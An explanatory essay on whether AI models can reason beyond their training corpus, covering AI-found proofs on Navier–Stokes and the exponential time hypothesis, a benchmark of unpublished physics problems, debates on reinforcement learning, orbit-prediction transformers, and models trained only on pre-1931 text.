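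The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out smoothly to reach unlimited speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced in September that they do. In the proof, a smooth force acts on a fluid at rest and produces a vortex that spirals inwards, stretching and speeding up without limit while its energy stays finite.

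OpenAI gave its agents four official variants of the problem. Two require a proof that the fluid always stays smooth, and two require a proof that it can break down. Different groups worked on different variants, so the initial prompts did not reveal which answer was right. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet.

Meanwhile, nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours on the easier Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, and found that they can break down. OpenAI then added that result to the Navier–Stokes agents' prompts and moved more agents to that problem. It also used its programming assistant, Codex, to pass useful ideas between groups. About 88 hours after the first agents started, a group of around 10,000 had a proof. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write it in Lean and verify it. Quanta Magazine reports that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence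 in the result, although the announcement caused controversy.

Part of the controversy concerns whether anyone had already written the answer. OpenAI started the project after hearing a rumour that two famous problems had been solved. The rumour turned out to be about Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had solved a version of the Euler problem in which an outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work before its release, but that it can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. The two proofs differ significantly, and OpenAI's Euler result has no outside force. A leak is therefore unlikely to explain the Navier–Stokes proof. But OpenAI did learn from the rumour, which was outside the corpus, that such problems might now be solvable.

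The second case is more relevant to the difference between truth and consensus. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a list of short logical conditions. Trying every assignment takes about 2ⁿ steps. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps. Theorists relied on it heavily because it implies that many other problems are hard too.

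In October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm that refutes it. As Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains, the running time is, apart from a less important factor,

2^(O(n log log n / √(log n))).

The fraction log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows, so no constant c works. But it shrinks very slowly. With logarithms to base 2, and ignoring the constant hidden in the O, the exponent is still n at 65,536 variables and falls to half of n only at 2²⁵⁶ variables. Fortnow expects no version of the algorithm will ever beat the solvers people use in practice.

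OpenAI supplied a Lean proof of a slightly weaker bound, which is enough to refute the hypothesis. Anthropic released its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and reported that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm without human input. The computer scientists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali soon posted simpler versions. By late November, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) had described an even simpler one.

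A model that estimated the truth by counting papers would probably have favoured the hypothesis, because so much of the literature assumed it. But the definitions in those same papers implied that it was false, so disproving it took reasoning but no new observations.

Some of these results did not need thousands of agents. The tokens used to find the solutions to ten open problems in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* would have cost roughly $2,000 in total. In some cases, people rather than a computer program checked the result. When a general-purpose model disproved the unit distance conjecture, an old problem about points in the plane, OpenAI had outside mathematicians check the proof, and they wrote a companion paper to explain it.

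Experts may still have work to do on a correct proof. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI calls its manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and describes asking outside experts to organise groups to study them. Fortnow still believes that P versus NP needs techniques that AI won't come up with on its own, although he has given up predicting what AI will prove next.

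### Unpublished physics

Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist in Bengaluru, wanted to know how well models could answer physics questions whose answers were not on the internet. He and his colleagues asked specialists for results they had worked out but never published, or for new variants of problems they had solved. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting 50 problems. A leading expert could typically solve one in about a day.

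One problem concerns a black string, a stretched-out version of a black hole, in four-dimensional spacetime. A published paper treats a similar case in five dimensions. A solver has to find or remember that paper, adapt its equations to four dimensions, deal with the points where they become singular, and calculate a number. Two weaker models used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged, a familiar kind of error in which a model reproduces what the corpus contains instead of what it implies.

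*I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) reports that in Raju's preliminary results in September, leading models solved about 60 per cent of the problems. By the time the set was complete, GPT-6 Astra was solving nearly 90 per cent. The researchers then gave Astra the human solutions and asked where it had gone wrong. Its output was that several of the human solutions contained mistakes. The experts checked and agreed, which raised Astra's score to 49 out of 50.

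Andreas Karch, who had contributed one of the faulty answers, told Kagan-Kans that he now has Astra check one of his old papers each day and gets comments on nearly every one.

| Agent | Problems solved with web access | Problems solved without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

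Chandra and colleagues ran each agent only once under each condition, so small differences mean little. Still, the best agents did as well or nearly as well without web search, even on problems that depend on formulas from particular papers. The researchers infer that the models have memorised large parts of the physics literature and can adapt known methods to new cases. Some contributors had used AI tools to work out their answers, so the researchers can't exclude leakage, but as far as they knew, no answer was publicly available.

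The one problem Astra failed gave a curve and asked for the equation that produced it, with some deliberate play on the terms. All the others started from a theory and asked for a consequence. Chandra and colleagues call them "turn-the-crank" problems and point out that AI agents had not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. From experience, though not from measurement, they think agents are poor at choosing interesting questions and at switching to a related, easier question when the first is too hard.

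### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

Reinforcement learning against a verifier trained the models to reason in this way. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue and colleagues compared pretrained models with versions trained further on problems with checkable answers. The trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models solved more of the problems at least once when given many attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training made models more likely to use reasoning they could already produce, and narrowed the range of problems they could solve.

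An invented example shows how both results can hold. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Suppose that, out of 100 problems, a pretrained model has p = 0.3 on 80, p = 0.02 on 15, and p = 0 on the other five. Training raises p to 0.9 on the 80 problems but reduces it to zero on the 15.

| | Expected to be solved in 1 attempt | Expected to be solved in 256 attempts |
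|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24 | 95 |
| After training | 72 | 80 |

One reply was that these experiments used too little training. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues trained a small model for much longer and on more varied tasks. It solved some kinds of problem that the original model failed to solve however many times it tried. Xumeng Wen and colleagues objected to the scoring, because a pretrained model given hundreds of attempts can reach a correct final number by faulty reasoning. When they required the reasoning to be correct as well, the trained models did better than the pretrained ones, even with many attempts.

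The proofs of 2026 make the original question look less important. A language model gives every possible text a nonzero probability, so in a trivial sense, a pretrained model could already produce any proof. If a model gets each step of a 300-step argument right 90 per cent of the time, it will complete the argument about once in 50 trillion attempts. If training raises the success rate per step to 99.9 per cent, the model will complete it 74 per cent of the time. Nobody could have used this ability before the training, even if the training could be described as drawing out an ability the model already had.

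These proofs don't show how much reinforcement learning contributed, however, because OpenAI has not reported how its pretrained model would do on Navier–Stokes with the same agents, tools and computing time. They do refute a stronger claim that people sometimes draw from Yue's work, that a system built on pretraining can only return reasoning already common in its corpus. When a verifier confirms a new argument and the model trains on it, the model is learning from text that no person wrote. A model that only imitates can't do better on average than its best demonstrator without some way of selecting among the demonstrators' answers, but that limit no longer applies once a verifier does the selecting.

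### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

A model can also predict data extremely well without learning the law behind them. Johannes Kepler described the paths of the planets accurately in the seventeenth century, and Isaac Newton later explained them with a law of gravity that also applies to tides and falling apples. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model trained to predict orbits would learn Newton's law.

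They simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position. It accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in positions in solar systems it had never encountered. The researchers then trained it a little further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. According to Newton, this force is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

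where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

The transformer predicted forces poorly. Vafa and colleagues took its predictions for five different samples of solar systems and ran a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. The program found a different nonsensical formula for each sample, including one that involved the cosine of the cosine of a mass. From the predictions of a comparison model that received the true masses, velocities and relative positions, it found Newton's law every time.

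That comparison is not entirely fair, because the orbits contained very little information about the planets' masses, a quantity in the formula that the comparison model received directly. Gravity pulls a planet with twice the mass twice as hard, but the planet also takes twice the force to accelerate, so it follows almost the same path around a heavy sun. The planets' pull on one another might have revealed their masses, but the simulation left it out. The missing information can't explain the transformer's poor predictions for our own solar system, because its further training included examples of the forces on those same planets.

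The board game Othello is a cleaner case, because the list of moves determines the position of every piece. Models trained on millions of games nearly always chose legal moves. But when Vafa and colleagues trained one to output the whole board, it often got pieces wrong while getting the set of legal next moves right. Different boards that allow the same next moves are equivalent for predicting which moves are legal, and the model tended to treat them as the same.

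Small changes to training can affect whether a network learns the underlying law. Vafa and colleagues cite earlier work in which a network recovered the law of gravity from orbits because its designers had built in Newton's laws of motion. In *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), Ziming Liu and colleagues used weaker assumptions. When they had a transformer predict continuous coordinates and trained it on slightly noisy orbits, it learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler did. When they also restricted it to the most recent positions, it could no longer fit a curve to the whole orbit, and it developed an internal representation of the force. The data had been enough to find the law, but ordinary training did not favor the law over a good description of the curves.

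Language models are trained on thousands of textbooks that state Newton's law, but they would face the same difficulty with a law that nobody has written down yet.

### Models trained on old text

A vintage model is a language model trained only on text from before a chosen date. Researchers can ask it questions that later discoveries answered. They know the answers, but the model's corpus should not contain them.

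When it appeared, talkie was the largest such model, with 13 billion parameters. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026, *Introducing talkie*) trained it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court cases. They also trained a "modern twin" on web text, using the same design and amount of computation. The modern twin did better on standard tests of knowledge, but its lead shrank by about half when they removed questions that would make no sense to someone in 1930. They suspect that much of the remaining gap comes from errors in scanned text and from the subjects that old books cover. The two models performed similarly on basic language and number tasks.

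Programming is a good test of reasoning beyond the corpus because digital computers did not exist in 1930. The researchers gave talkie a few example Python programs and up to 100 attempts at each new problem. It solved a few, but far fewer than the modern twin did, and every correct answer was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the best case, the prompt contained a program that encodes a message by shifting each letter along the alphabet, and talkie wrote the decoding program by changing a plus sign to a minus. Performance improved slowly with model size.

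Keeping later text out of the corpus is hard. When someone asked talkie who was president of the United States in 1936, its answer named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed laws from his New Deal. Old books often have modern introductions or catalogue notes, and a recent document can get in if it has the wrong date.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, took more precautions. They removed library stamps, web addresses and editorial notes from a corpus of 54 billion tokens, then trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters. Developers often use answers written by a current model for post-training, which can introduce modern ideas. Luo and colleagues instead took the answers from old documents and rejected any that used a word missing from its source, apart from a short list of common function words. TypewriterLM predicted descriptions of events after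 1913 less well than descriptions of earlier events, while a modern model predicted both about equally well. The researchers don't claim to have removed every leak.

Michael Hla's GPT-1900 has an earlier cut-off and only 3.29 billion parameters. Luo and colleagues compared all three on multiple-choice tests of science and common sense, where guessing would score about 25 per cent.

| Model | Text up to | Easier science questions (%) | Harder science questions (%) | Common sense (%) |
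|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 36.7 | 23.9 | 32.3 |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 43.3 | 27.9 | 36.1 |
| talkie | 1930 | 55.8 | 35.6 | 49.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, a modern model | 2025 | 77.4 | 51.6 | 65.9 |

GPT-1900 does no better than guessing on the harder questions, which come from school science exams. So if it can't derive a new theory of physics, that is very weak evidence about what the books of 1900 imply.

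Vintage models are also better at recognising a good answer than at writing one, so a test that requires them to write out a theory relies on their weaker skill. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on English texts from 1831 to 1930. On fill-in-the-gap questions with several possible completions, talkie gave the authentic one the highest probability 39.5 per cent of the time, compared with 18.2 per cent for its modern twin. When models had to write their own answers, those trained only on historical text could not compete with commercial ones.

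### Could a model have discovered relativity?

In the most ambitious test of this kind, proposed by Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, and reported by Levine and colleagues, a model trained on text up to 1911 would have to independently discover general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. Of the three vintage models, only TypewriterLM has a roughly suitable cut-off. The 1930 cut-off is too late because many books had been written about general relativity by then, and the 1900 cut-off is too early because it excludes even the special theory of 1905, on which Einstein built.

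In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) argues that language models cannot pass such a test. He distinguishes three kinds of inference. Deduction derives consequences from premises, induction finds general patterns in many observations, and abduction proposes a new hypothesis to explain something surprising. Einstein could not have deduced his starting assumptions, because they were premises. Zahavy argues that Einstein could not have found them by induction either, because hardly any data conflicted with Newton. The only known anomaly was a tiny, unexplained shift in Mercury's orbit.

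That leaves abduction, which Zahavy holds Einstein managed by imagining physical situations, such as what a person would feel while falling. He accepts that a modern language model could plausibly do the deduction if given Einstein's assumptions, but thinks it could not invent them. He thinks that would take a system that can simulate the physical world and connect its symbols to something like sensation.

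The scarcity of anomalies is a good argument against discovery by finding patterns in measurements alone, but a weaker one against discovery from text, which contained more than anomalies. By Zahavy's own account, experiments had shown, to about one part in a billion, that the mass that determines how strongly gravity pulls on an object equals the mass that determines how hard it is to accelerate. In Newton's theory, this is a coincidence. Taking it as a clue leads to the idea that a person in free fall can't feel gravity, and then to the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally the same. Text describes falling, lifts and spinning buckets in great detail, so a reasoner may not need a body to run the thought experiment.

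Language models can do some abduction. GPT-4o did a simple form of it when it worked out which chatbot would explain a set of replies, although it was choosing among descriptions it had already learned, and Einstein had no such list. The proofs of 2026 are somewhat better evidence, since someone had to think of the inward-spiralling vortex before anyone could prove that it breaks down. But that work still took the equations as fixed, and a checker could verify the result. Zahavy's argument, written in January before these proofs, is about choosing the equations themselves. The absence of a major AI breakthrough in theoretical physics fits his view, but it also fits the simpler explanation that such breakthroughs are rare and the tools are new.

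The corpus of 1911 did contain one way to check a candidate theory. General relativity predicts that the point at which a planet comes closest to the sun moves forward on each orbit by an angle of

6πGM / (a(1 − e²)c²),

where M is the mass of the sun, a and e describe the size and shape of the orbit, and c is the speed of light. Astronomers already knew all these quantities. For Mercury, the formula gives 43 arcseconds per century, which matches the unexplained shift they had measured. A rival theory that Gunnar Nordström published in 1913 gives about 7 arcseconds in the wrong direction. A model that proposed both theories could have used this number to reject Nordström's.

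A proper version of the test would need a far more capable vintage model, and nobody knows whether enough old text survives to train one. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, which they think is enough to train a model comparable to the original ChatGPT. No model at that level has found new physics from modern text either. A weak model's failure can also be misleading. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved only about half of Raju's problems, yet Astra's answers prove that known physics was enough to solve nearly all the rest. A success would need careful checking too, because later text can leak into the training data. A model that knows about Roosevelt's presidency may also have been trained on a passage about curved spacetime.

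Even a model that wrote down Einstein's equations from the text of 1911 could not have been sure that they were true. Unseen matter near the sun could also have explained Mercury's orbit, and astronomers had proposed both an undiscovered planet and clouds of dust. General relativity also predicts that light passing the edge of the sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds, twice what Newton's theory gives if light falls like ordinary matter. Nobody had measured this bending in 1911, so no document contained the result. Astronomers measured it in 1919, when a total eclipse let them photograph the stars around the sun.
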